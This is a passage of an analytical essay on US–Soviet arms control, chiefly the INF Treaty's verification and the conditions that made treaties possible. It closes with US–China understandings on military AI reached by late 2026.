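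In April the US secretary of state, George Shultz, pressed Gorbachev to also include shorter-range missiles, among them the new SS-23, or Oka. The Soviets had tested it to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. Gorbachev agreed while Akhromeyev was out of the room, and many officers never forgave him for it. Their grievance was weaker than it looked, because an internal Soviet paper from that October put the range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometres and advised against telling the Americans. The defence minister had called the Oka concession a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him in May, using the embarrassment caused when a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square.

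In July Gorbachev offered to give up both classes of missile worldwide, including those in Asia. The last big obstacle was 72 ageing West German Pershing IA missiles with American warheads. The United States refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons, but on 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the superpowers had carried out their agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December.

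### What the treaty abolished

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Each side had three years from 1 June 1988 to destroy its missiles and launchers, and could not produce or test such missiles again. The ban did not apply to missiles fired from ships or aircraft. Each side could also remove and reuse the nuclear warheads from the missiles it destroyed. The missiles amounted to only 3 or 4 percent of existing nuclear arsenals.

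By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, gives this breakdown:

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889 (including 654 SS-20s) | 677 (443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs) |
| Range of 500 to 1,000 km | 957 (718 SS-12s, 239 SS-23s) | 169 (all Pershing IAs) |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

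The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the difference in warheads was larger still because each SS-20 carried three. Geography made the exchange less uneven than it looks. Soviet missiles in these classes could reach no US territory except part of Alaska, whereas a Pershing II in West Germany could hit Soviet territory in about 15 minutes. Soviet leaders feared that it could kill them before they had time to react, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists insisted that it lacked the range and accuracy to do this, but the Soviets never believed them.

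The Soviet Union could also still hit Western Europe with its long-range missiles. Bohlen and colleagues think this "strategic insurance" gave both governments more freedom to bargain. Akhromeyev's planners expected a Europe with fewer nuclear weapons to favour the larger Soviet army, and Kissinger and Nixon attacked the treaty for the same reason. Gorbachev also wanted a treaty halving long-range weapons and saw this one as a step towards it.

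The treaty established parity by leaving both sides with none of the missiles it covered. The negotiators also had to prevent either side from gaining an advantage while the missiles were being eliminated. After 29 months, each side's deployed launchers together could be able to fire no more than 171 intermediate-range warheads at once. That limit allowed the Soviets 57 SS-20s, while the Americans could still have kept all 120 of their Pershing IIs in Europe.

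### How the inspections worked

The system started with an exchange of data. Each government told the other how many missiles, launchers and related items it had, where they were and what they looked like, with site diagrams and measurements. It then had to report any it moved or destroyed, usually within 48 hours, through communication centres that both countries staffed day and night.

Inspectors checked these declarations in several ways:

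- *Baseline inspections*, in July and August 1988, compared the declared numbers with what was on each site. American teams made 129 visits, including 16 to sites already declared empty.
- *Elimination inspections* let teams of up to 20 people watch as the other side burned, crushed, cut up or blew up its missiles. The Soviets destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them without warheads.
- *Close-out inspections* confirmed that a base or support facility had stopped all banned activity.
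- *Short-notice inspections* looked for missiles that had stayed behind or returned. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all.

A short-notice inspection gave the host little time to hide anything. The inspectors announced their arrival at least 16 hours ahead but did not name the site until four to 24 hours after they landed. The host then had one hour to stop any missile from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The inspectors could look into any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

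Two factories needed permanent monitoring. The plant at Votkinsk, in central Russia, had assembled SS-20s and still assembled the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile with a very similar second stage that differed in length by only a few centimetres. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the plant, patrolled its perimeter and checked every vehicle that could have carried an SS-20. They could X-ray railcars and have up to eight missile canisters a year opened, but could never enter the factory. Soviet inspectors did the same job at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the Pershing II, but used weighing scales instead of X-rays.

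The X-ray machine caused the worst dispute. In March 1989 the Soviets sent three railcars out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them, saying the two sides had not yet agreed that the equipment was ready. Secretary of State James Baker complained to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries settled the matter after five days of meetings at the plant. By May 1991 the United States had made more than 400 inspections and the Soviet Union 230.

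### Why zero was easier to check

The treaty's total ban was easier to verify than a numerical limit would have been. If the treaty had allowed each side 100 missiles and the Soviet Union had secretly kept 120, inspectors who found 30 at one base would also have needed to count the missiles at every other base before any could be moved. Under the ban, one missile in the wrong place was enough to prove a violation. The ban also removed the legitimate reasons for training crews, making spare parts and flight-testing missiles, so satellites and radar had more chances to detect suspicious activity.

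The limit of zero still left some ambiguity, because the SS-25 resembled the banned SS-20 and even moved into some of its old bases. Inspectors at those bases used radiation detectors to tell the SS-25's single warhead from the SS-20's three. Up to six times a year, each side could also ask the other to open the roofs at a base for mobile intercontinental missiles so that satellites could photograph what was inside.

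The verification system also could not rule out a secret stockpile. In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director conceded that the Soviets might still be able to hide a missile somewhere. How much this mattered depended on the standard of verification. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the Nixon administration had from 1969 asked only for "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States could detect violations and respond before they created a serious military risk. A few hidden missiles that the Soviets could not test, or use to train crews in the open, would hardly have changed the military balance.

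### The American retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

In March 1987 the United States had proposed a much more intrusive system, under which inspectors could visit any suspicious site at short notice and the host could not refuse. An official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*) that the Soviets could in principle demand to see CIA headquarters, and that the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's.

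Some of the proposal's supporters did not expect to have to carry it out. According to The Foreign Service Journal, substantial elements in the Reagan administration did not want any achievable agreement, and argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because such inspections were unrealistic. Nixon's White House had used the same tactic in 1970, when it attached inspections to its offer of a ban on MIRVs. This time the Soviets announced, in late March, that they would accept inspections at any time and place, and in April Gorbachev offered Shultz even more than the Americans were prepared to accept.

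American agencies then began to think about Soviet inspectors in the United States. Time reported resistance from the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies, and quoted a Pentagon official who said the idea of Soviet inspectors in a missile factory "drove our people up the wall". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* described one plan under discussion that would have stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country, with access to suspect sites on two hours' notice. In August Reagan approved a proposal that sharply limited short-notice visits and withdrew the demand for continuous inspection inside Soviet missile plants.

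The White House argued that a worldwide ban made the tougher inspections unnecessary, since neither side would have any legal factories or launch sites left to inspect. This was partly true, and the timing fits, because Gorbachev had accepted the worldwide ban only in July. But a ban does not stop secret production at an undeclared site, which the "anywhere" inspections were meant to address. The FBI's and CIA's objections concerned American secrets and would have applied whether or not the ban was total.

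Both the American and Soviet governments had secrets that inspectors might discover, and the American secrets became a problem once the Soviets accepted inspections. During the Washington summit, Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber under the next treaty, but the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

The final system fits the advice McDonnell now gives negotiators, which is to make inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but not so intrusive that they become a way to gather intelligence. Inspectors could ask for a photograph, for example, but an escort from the host country took it. Conservatives such as Senator Orrin Hatch complained that the revised American plan was too weak.

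### Why the talks succeeded the second time

The American missiles gave the Soviet Union something to bargain for. In 1981 it could keep its SS-20s and hope that protesters would stop the deployment, but by 1985 it could get rid of the Pershings only by negotiating. In the Politburo's record of 26 February 1987, published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev argues that Western Europe would not agree to remove the Pershings without a further Soviet concession. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the Soviets preferred losing all their own missiles to accepting a treaty that let the American ones stay.

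Yet the missiles had been arriving since November 1983, and at first they ended the talks. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, thought Reagan's toughness had backfired by making Moscow prepare for a long confrontation. The talks made no real progress until 1986. Western deployments therefore better explain why Moscow wanted this particular trade than when it agreed to it.

The weak Soviet economy is another common explanation for the treaty. Gorbachev questioned why the military took so much of the country's resources, and his aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that reviving the country meant freeing it from the arms race. However, the treaty can have saved little money, since it covered a small part of the arsenal and some of the missiles were expensive to destroy. Economic weakness gave Gorbachev a reason to end the arms race as a whole, and the treaty was a way to start. In 1988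 he began reducing his armed forces without an equivalent American reduction. Pressure from the Pershings cannot account for those cuts, which the Center for History and New Media attributes to both economic weakness and his commitment to reform.

New ideas mattered too. One historian credits Sakharov's speech with breaking the package, but Savranskaya and Blanton find that Soviet documents point to other people, above all Yakovlev, who argued from the American political calendar. Gorbachev had told the Politburo to stop being afraid of SDI in March 1986, almost a year before he acted on that advice. Sakharov and the other scientists probably reassured him that the concession was safe, and Yakovlev persuaded him that it was urgent.

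Reagan sincerely disliked nuclear weapons, and this affected policy. He took up the abolition plan when most of his officials wanted to dismiss it, and he overruled his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with conventional warheads. But he held the same views in 1983, when the talks failed, and at Reykjavik his attachment to SDI prevented a deal. By 1987 he also needed a success after Iran–Contra. His approval rating rose from 50 to 58 percent after the summit.

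Of the changes before the treaty, Gorbachev's arrival best fits the timing. But a new leader was not enough by himself, since Gorbachev took almost two years to stop tying a missile agreement to limits on SDI. He also might have had less reason to bargain without the Pershings.

Mutual trust is a less convincing explanation. Two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that protected Soviet advantages, and described his reforms as a "breathing space" before a further increase in Soviet power. Gorbachev agreed to give up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan did. The American government could sign without settling its internal argument about Soviet intentions because it could watch the missiles being destroyed. This supports the conditional version of the race explanation, although relations had already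 improved.

### Violation and collapse

The inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, and from then on each side could monitor compliance only by national technical means, such as satellites. Between 2005 and 2007 senior Russian officials suggested that Russia might leave the treaty unless other states accepted the same ban. The treaty did not apply to China, which could build the missiles that Russia and the United States had given up.

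In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by developing a new medium-range missile. The State Department repeated the charge in its annual reports through 2018, and Russia accused the United States of violations in return. NATO's secretary general said that the allies considered a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment". President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, his administration gave six months' notice the following February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019 (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021).

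Richter points out that by 2014 the two sides had no recent shared data to settle their accusations. A longer inspection period might have helped, but inspectors might still have missed the new missile, because the treaty gave them access only to declared sites and two factories. The United States detected the violation without inspections but had no way to make Russia stop. The treaty had created a Special Verification Commission for such disputes, but Bohlen and colleagues noted in 2012 that it had last met in 2003. Sokov blames both governments for relying on occasional meetings and public statements instead of using the commission properly, though he doubts that anyone can know whether doing so would have saved the treaty.

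Both governments also had less reason to want the treaty than in 1987. China and North Korea were developing missiles with the banned ranges, and officials in Moscow and Washington had come to see the treaty as limiting how they could respond.

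## Which conditions made the four treaties possible

While signing these treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union also failed to agree on other limits, sometimes in the same talks. Comparing the four treaties with five of those failures helps narrow down which conditions mattered. Three of the failures are part of the treaties' history: the failed bans on all nuclear tests and on MIRVs, and the dispute over space-based defences. The other two, Open Skies and SALT II, need a short account before the comparison, as does a treaty that both governments signed and one secretly broke.

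### Open Skies, SALT II and the Biological Weapons Convention

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their armed forces and let each other's aircraft photograph them. This would have made it harder for either side to prepare a surprise attack unnoticed. Khrushchev rejected the idea at dinner that evening. According to McDonnell, Khrushchev objected that it would only confirm the fragmentary information the two intelligence services already had.

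Cheating on Open Skies would have been obvious, because a government could break the agreement only by refusing a flight or denying the aircraft help on the ground. The difficulty was that the flights would have revealed more to the Americans than to the Soviets. The Soviets already knew where American bases were, while the Americans knew little about the Soviet interior and could have used the photographs to choose targets. The day before he made the proposal, Eisenhower told British colleagues that the United States would lose nothing by it. He was probably sincere, but he also stood to gain if Moscow refused and looked opposed to peace. At lunch with the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, he discussed inspection in general and did not mention overflights. A treaty based on his idea followed in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

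President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, a ceiling that was to fall to 2,250. The Senate argued largely about whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating. The United States had just lost the listening posts in Iran that it used to track Soviet missile tests, because of the revolution there. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Sokov takes this as evidence that arms control cannot mend a bad relationship. Both governments more or less kept to the treaty's main limits anyway, until 1986.

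The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, so it gave up nothing by signing. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and only in 1992 did the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admit that the military was responsible.

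Inspecting for germ weapons is hard because, as Daley points out, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant is full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. A signature is therefore poor evidence of compliance, so the convention does not count here as a fifth success.

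### Nine negotiations compared

This table describes how things looked to the two governments at the time. Several entries are matters of judgement, especially those on relative advantage and the gain from breakout.

| Negotiation and outcome | Detectable without intrusion? | Relative advantage | Expected gain from breakout | Recent crisis or public pressure | Leaders' domestic position | Left unrestricted |
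|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies, 1955: failed | Yes | US would learn more | Small | Public demand for a summit | Eisenhower secure; Soviet leadership unsettled since Stalin's death | All weapons |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1958–63: failed | Not for small underground tests | Disputed | Disputed | Fallout; Cuba | Kennedy doubtful of the Senate | Building and deploying bombs |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963: signed | Yes | Disputed | Small | Fallout; Cuba | Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs | Underground tests |
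| MIRV ban, 1969–70: failed | Yes, until testing was complete | US far ahead | Large under the US offer | Pressure from Congress | Nixon determined to keep MIRVs | Production (US offer) or testing (Soviet offer) |
| ABM Treaty, 1972: signed | Yes | US ahead on paper; Soviets had a working system | Small | No recent crisis | Nixon facing an election and a sceptical Congress | Offensive missiles |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972: signed | Yes | Soviets ahead in launchers, US in warheads | Small | No recent crisis | Nixon facing an election, without money for launchers | Warheads, bombers, mobile missiles |
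| SALT II, 1979: signed, not ratified | Mostly | Equal totals; heavier Soviet missiles | Disputed | Afghanistan, after signing | Carter weak in the Senate | Accuracy, much modernisation |
| Limits on space-based defence, 1985–86: failed | Tests in orbit, but not laboratory work | US ahead | Large, in Soviet fears | War scare of 1983 | Reagan committed to SDI | Laboratory research |
| INF Treaty, 1987: signed | No | Soviets gave up more missiles; US gave up those nearest Moscow | Small | War scare; European protests | Reagan hurt by Iran–Contra; Gorbachev in control of the military | Missiles at sea and in the air; long-range missiles |

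No single condition in the table separates the successes from the failures. Open Skies would have been the easiest of the nine cases to verify, but it failed within about two hours of being proposed. The mobile missiles that the INF Treaty abolished were hard to track from outside, but the treaty succeeded because both governments let inspectors in.

### What inspection gives away

Rivals who fear cheating could in principle inspect each other, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that access that exposes cheating also exposes weaknesses an enemy could exploit. They call this conflict the *transparency–security trade-off*. By 1951, the CIA had warned that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but would also reveal more American secrets.

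In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches. An attempt costs c and succeeds in any round with probability s, in which case everybody learns of it. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher notices it with probability p. Let G be the cheat's gain from having the new weapon rather than being punished, and let S be what an agreement saves the two sides by sparing them an arms race or a war. Without inspectors, an agreement can hold only if

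δ[s + p(1 − s)]S ≥ δsG − c,

where δ is again the weight that a government gives to the next round. The right side is the expected profit from trying to arm. The left side is the largest reward the watcher can offer for honesty, multiplied by the chance that a cheat will lose it.

With δ = 0.9, s = 0.2, c = 0.1 and S = 2, the watcher needs at least a 31 percent chance of noticing each attempt if the weapon gives the cheat a gain of 5, and at least a 68 percent chance if the gain is 8. The same satellites may therefore be good enough for one limit but not for another, depending on how much a violator could gain.

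Inspectors make cheating easier to detect, but they may also learn things that would help their own government in a war. If they learn enough, their government gains more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, so the other side refuses to grant that much access. Agreement is possible only if each side can safely grant enough access to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspectors could learn only whether the other side was cheating, two rivals could always strike a bargain, however tempting the weapon.

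Much of the table fits the historical record. Khrushchev refused access that would have exposed Soviet weakness, in 1955 and again in the test ban talks, and the three treaties signed by 1972 covered things that each side could watch from outside. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which take years to build in plain view, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

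Their account of the INF Treaty is more debatable. They argue that both governments came to see inspection as less dangerous. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The Americans devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of a legal one. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Akhromeyev complained that inspectors in Europe would see how disorganised the Soviet divisions there were, and the politicians overruled him. Their argument explains why the treaty could include inspectors, but it explains the timing less well. The earlier talks broke down over the arrival of American missiles, and Gorbachev then delayed an agreement for months because of SDI.

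The proposed MIRV ban fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation worst. Kissinger's advisers thought the United States could monitor the ban without inspectors, and the White House asked for inspectors so that Moscow would refuse. Coe and Vaynman maintain that the wish for superiority cannot prevent a deal by itself, because even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. In their model, the stronger side can take its advantage as a better settlement of some other dispute. But it is hard to see what Moscow could have offered Nixon in place of MIRVs, which he was determined to keep.

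Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have also studied which technologies make the trade-off most severe. As Daley explains, they look at two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and therefore how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn. The prospects for arms control are best when a technology has few uses and is easy to recognise, such as a long-range missile in a silo, and worst when it is widely used and hard to recognise.

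Spacecraft moved from one group to the other. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell them from weapons. By the 1970s they served many military and commercial purposes, and a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. But most of the contrasts in the table are within a single technology. The same bombs can explode above or below ground, and a missile with MIRVs had no more civilian use than a missile without them. Vaynman and Volpe's two properties help explain why some technologies are harder to limit than others, but not why the superpowers limited launchers and refused to limit warheads.

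### Who gains, and how soon

McDonnell gives more weight to the advantage each side expects to gain over the other. He compared Open Skies, the 1958–61 testing moratorium and the 1964–66 understanding on NATO's nuclear weapons that opened the way to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. He concluded that rivals are more likely to cooperate when officials do not expect the agreement to shift the balance between them, when officials look years ahead, and when cheating is hard to conceal. None of the four treaties is among his cases, so they are a fair test of his conclusions.

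The claim about long time horizons fits these cases poorly. Nixon wanted an agreement before the 1972 election, and Yakovlev pressed for one before Reagan left office. Impatience can help complete a negotiation, although it wrecked one when Eisenhower surprised the Soviets in public.

Relative advantage is a better explanation, though not in the strict form McDonnell gives it, because officials worried about it in every case. In 1963 they disagreed about which side would gain. In 1972 each side was ahead in something. In 1987 the Soviet Union gave up more missiles but removed a threat to its capital. None of the four treaties required a government to surrender a lead it expected to be both large and lasting. A MIRV ban would have required that of Nixon, and limits on SDI would have required something comparable of Reagan, who hoped for a shield that would protect the whole country.

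It is hard to separate the effect of better monitoring from that of a changed military balance. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to check. The Soviets refused, but in 1972 they accepted a freeze on launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which made inspectors unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe note that Soviet missiles and space rockets had shared boosters and launch sites in the early 1960s, whereas by the 1970s the missiles stood in silos and were easy to tell apart. But the military balance had changed too. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, while the one in 1972 left it ahead in launchers. Satellites had also improved by 1972, though the United States had been photographing Soviet territory from orbit since 1960. All these changes favoured agreement,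 and nobody can tell from the two cases alone which of them was decisive.

### Doubt and shared ideas

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political upheaval can make arms control agreements easier to reach. In her view, when a state has a new leader, a new cabinet or public unrest, its rival becomes less certain of its low opinion of that state, and that doubt can be enough to make an agreement worth trying. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states in that time.

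Suppose an inspected treaty is worth 4 to the United States if the Soviet government means to keep it, and −2 if it means to cheat. If American officials put the chance of honest intentions at 10 percent, the treaty is worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4, and they stay out. If a new Soviet leader raises that chance to 50 percent, the treaty is worth 1, and they sign, although they still think cheating is as likely as not. Vaynman calls signing under this kind of uncertainty *risking* and expects such treaties to have strict monitoring. Friendly governments that become less sure of each other put their informal understandings into writing, with light monitoring, which she calls *hedging*.

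The INF Treaty is Vaynman's leading example, and it fits well. When Reagan's officials met in his Miami hotel room on 10 September 1987, they were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The Soviets had doubts too. Vaynman cites a Soviet assessment from December 1986 that described Reagan as being in a "serious position" at home.

The earlier treaties fit Vaynman's claim less well. Kennedy and Khrushchev had dealt with each other for more than two years by the summer of 1963, and Nixon and Brezhnev for more than three by May 1972. Upheaval also did not always bring agreement. Open Skies failed two years after Stalin's death, and the missile talks collapsed a year after Brezhnev's. These cases do not refute Vaynman, who claims only that upheaval improves the odds on average, but the earlier treaties show that agreement does not require upheaval.

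The political scientist Emanuel Adler credited experts instead. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), he argued that American scientists and strategists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960, persuaded their own government, and then spread it to Soviet colleagues, partly through private conferences. His main case is the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet turn against missile defence between 1967 and 1970 fits his account.

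However, Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds, including the American defence programme. On other occasions, too, expert agreement was not enough. Nixon ignored the advisers who thought a MIRV ban was feasible, and Soviet scientists publicly denied the theory of muffled explosions that they accepted in private. Shared ideas helped governments see what a bargain could look like, but reaching one still depended on leaders wanting it.

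### Whether the treaties needed a thaw

The two countries may have signed treaties only when they had stopped behaving like bitter rivals. If so, we could learn little from the treaties about what bitter rivals can do. The link Sokov finds between arms control and the wider relationship supports this explanation. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and none in the following decade. They conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability.

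The state of relations at each signing, and at the Geneva summit of 1955, was more mixed than this suggests.

| Date | Signs of a thaw | Signs of hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 1955, Open Skies proposal | Joint withdrawal from Austria agreed in May; first such summit since 1945 | West Germany joined NATO and Moscow founded the Warsaw Pact, both in May |
| 5 August 1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy's speech of 10 June; hotline agreement of 20 June | Missile crisis nine months earlier; Kennedy's anti-communist speech in West Berlin on 26 June |
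| 26 May 1972, ABM Treaty and SALT I | Agreement on the status of Berlin in September 1971 | US mining of Haiphong on 8 May; Soviet aid to North Vietnam |
| 18 June 1979, SALT II | Summit in Vienna | Disputes over Soviet and Cuban intervention in Africa; SS-20 deployments |
| 8 December 1987, INF Treaty | Summits in 1985 and 1986; Soviet reforms | Soviet troops in Afghanistan, fighting rebels whom the US was arming |

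The objection is strongest for 1972. Both governments were already pursuing *détente*, a deliberate easing of tension, and they protected it even while American mines were closing a port that Soviet ships used. The 1963 thaw was only eight weeks old when the test ban was signed. Kennedy had opened it with a speech announcing the test ban talks, so the negotiations were part of the thaw, not simply a result of it. The INF Treaty lies somewhere in between. Vaynman calls her chapter on it "Agreement at the Height of Tension", but that title fits 1983, when the talks failed, better than 1987, when the treaty was signed.

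Better relations were also not enough to produce agreement. Open Skies failed during one of the most hopeful summers of the early Cold War. In July 1963 the same negotiators in the same city gave up on a comprehensive test ban and concluded a limited one. The talks that produced the ABM Treaty failed to ban MIRVs. In both sets of talks, relations were almost the same for the proposal that succeeded and the one that failed, so what the governments proposed to limit must explain the different outcomes.

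The objection is partly right, because the two governments concluded none of the four treaties during an acute confrontation. The shooting down of the U-2, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the invasion of Afghanistan each stopped or delayed an agreement. Leaders apparently need some months in which both are willing to keep a quarrel from spoiling the talks, which is far less than an end to rivalry. Sokov even thinks it helped that Cold War leaders expected their conflict to last for decades, because that gave them a reason to make it safer. He believes Russia and the West are now less interested in rules because each hopes to win soon.

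### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray doubted that timing could help. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) quotes his best-known line, "arms control works best when least needed". According to LibraryCat's description of his *House of Cards*, Gray argued that the more strongly states are driven to fight each other, the less willing they are to accept serious limits, so arms control must be either impossible or unimportant. He drew his evidence from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and from the strategic arms talks that began in 1969.

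Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States today needs no arms control with Britain or France and cannot get a useful agreement from Russia or China, because those two states want to overturn the international order that Washington wants to preserve. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that governments become attached to the arms control process and hesitate to act when the other side cheats, which gives a hostile state another reason to sign and then ignore its promises.

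Gray is right that hostility increases the need for limits and reduces the chance of getting them, but his conclusion does not follow from those two trends. Suppose hostility, h, ranges from 0 to 1, the need for arms control equals h, and the chance of achieving it equals 1 − h. The expected benefit is then h(1 − h). It is zero at both extremes, because close friends do not need a treaty and states bent on war cannot get one, and it peaks at 0.25 when h = 0.5. On these assumptions, arms control is most useful between rivals who are hostile enough to threaten each other and cautious enough to fear the result. To support his conclusion, Gray would need to show that the chance of agreement falls to zero before the need becomes serious.

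The events of 1963 are evidence against Gray's paradox. The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly gone to war over Cuba the previous October, so they plainly needed to reduce the danger, and they signed a treaty. A defender of Gray can answer that the treaty was unimportant because testing continued underground. But if every treaty that rivals sign counts as unimportant because they were able to sign it, no evidence could count against the paradox. A fairer test is whether a government gave up something it would otherwise have done. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs still wanted to test in every environment, and that August the Limited Test Ban Treaty ruled out all but underground tests. The ABM Treaty stopped construction of a second American missile defence site. Both superpowers destroyed new and usable missiles under the INF Treaty.

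Trachtenberg objects that the ABM Treaty did not achieve its purpose. American officials hoped that leaving cities undefended would persuade the Soviets not to build large offensive forces, but the biggest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy other missiles came afterwards. He is right about the build-up, and the hope was naive, but the treaty did not restrict offensive missiles, and the agreement that accompanied it deliberately allowed both sides to add warheads. The limit on defences held for three decades, apart from the Krasnoyarsk radar. As *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out, the treaty also served other aims, so failing to achieve one of them does not make it worthless.

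Gray's argument is more convincing as a claim about how far rivals will go in limiting weapons. Each of the four treaties left the two governments another way to compete, and they used it. They refused limits where one of them expected a decisive advantage. During the Cold War, important weapons were harder to limit than unimportant ones, but not impossible to limit.

### Necessary and helpful conditions

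Two conditions look close to necessary for a limit that both rivals keep. The first is that each side can detect serious cheating in time to respond, using only the access the other will grant. This was true of all four treaties when they were signed, but not of the comprehensive test ban. Governments can easily sign a promise they cannot verify, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union did not keep that promise.

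The other condition is that neither side has to give up a lead that it believes will be large and lasting. The advantages only had to be small, uncertain or balanced by others, so the two sides did not need rough parity across their whole arsenals. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. This condition includes a low gain from breakout, because a side that could win decisively by leaving an agreement would in effect give up that victory by staying.

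Those two conditions were not enough, since SALT II more or less met both and still failed in the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leaders must also want an agreement and be able to get it approved at home. Winning approval probably required leaving something unrestricted, as when Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs more underground tests. But modest aims did not guarantee success, since Open Skies restricted no weapons and still failed.

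Other conditions helped, but the four treaties did not all depend on them. A recent crisis and public fear of fallout pushed Kennedy and Khrushchev towards a treaty, but Nixon and Brezhnev signed two without a comparable scare. Upheaval at home mattered much more in 1987 than in 1963. On-site inspection was essential for mobile missiles, but the other three treaties did without it.

Nine cases cannot prove much more than this. If they were independent, an irrelevant yes-or-no condition would match all nine outcomes by chance once in 512 times. But the ABM Treaty and SALT I came from one negotiation, as did the two test bans, and the same few people took part in several others. If the nine amount to only five independent cases, a chance match happens once in 32 times, and a scholar who tries 20 irrelevant conditions has a 47 percent chance of finding at least one that matches every outcome.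 People who propose explanations for these treaties also already know how the talks ended.

The choice of cases also biases the table, which contains only limits that somebody proposed seriously enough to leave a record. Governments seldom open talks about a weapon they are sure they want to keep, so such weapons are missing from the table. It therefore probably understates how much of an obstacle relative advantage was.

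## What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had reached four understandings about AI. Two were promises to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions, and two set up ways for the governments to talk. None was a binding limit. The two governments' accounts of the latest one do not match.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

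In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan quotes the phrase from the White House's summary of the meeting. China had already warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

The statement is a *political commitment*, a public promise by leaders that creates no legal obligation, and it has no means of verification. The two governments gave up little by making it, because neither had said that it wanted computers to decide on nuclear war. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow such uses of AI but have not formally renounced them.

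### The September agreement

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The talks grew out of trade negotiations. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue that would let each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted a session at that month's trade consultations as the first AI dialogue under that mechanism.

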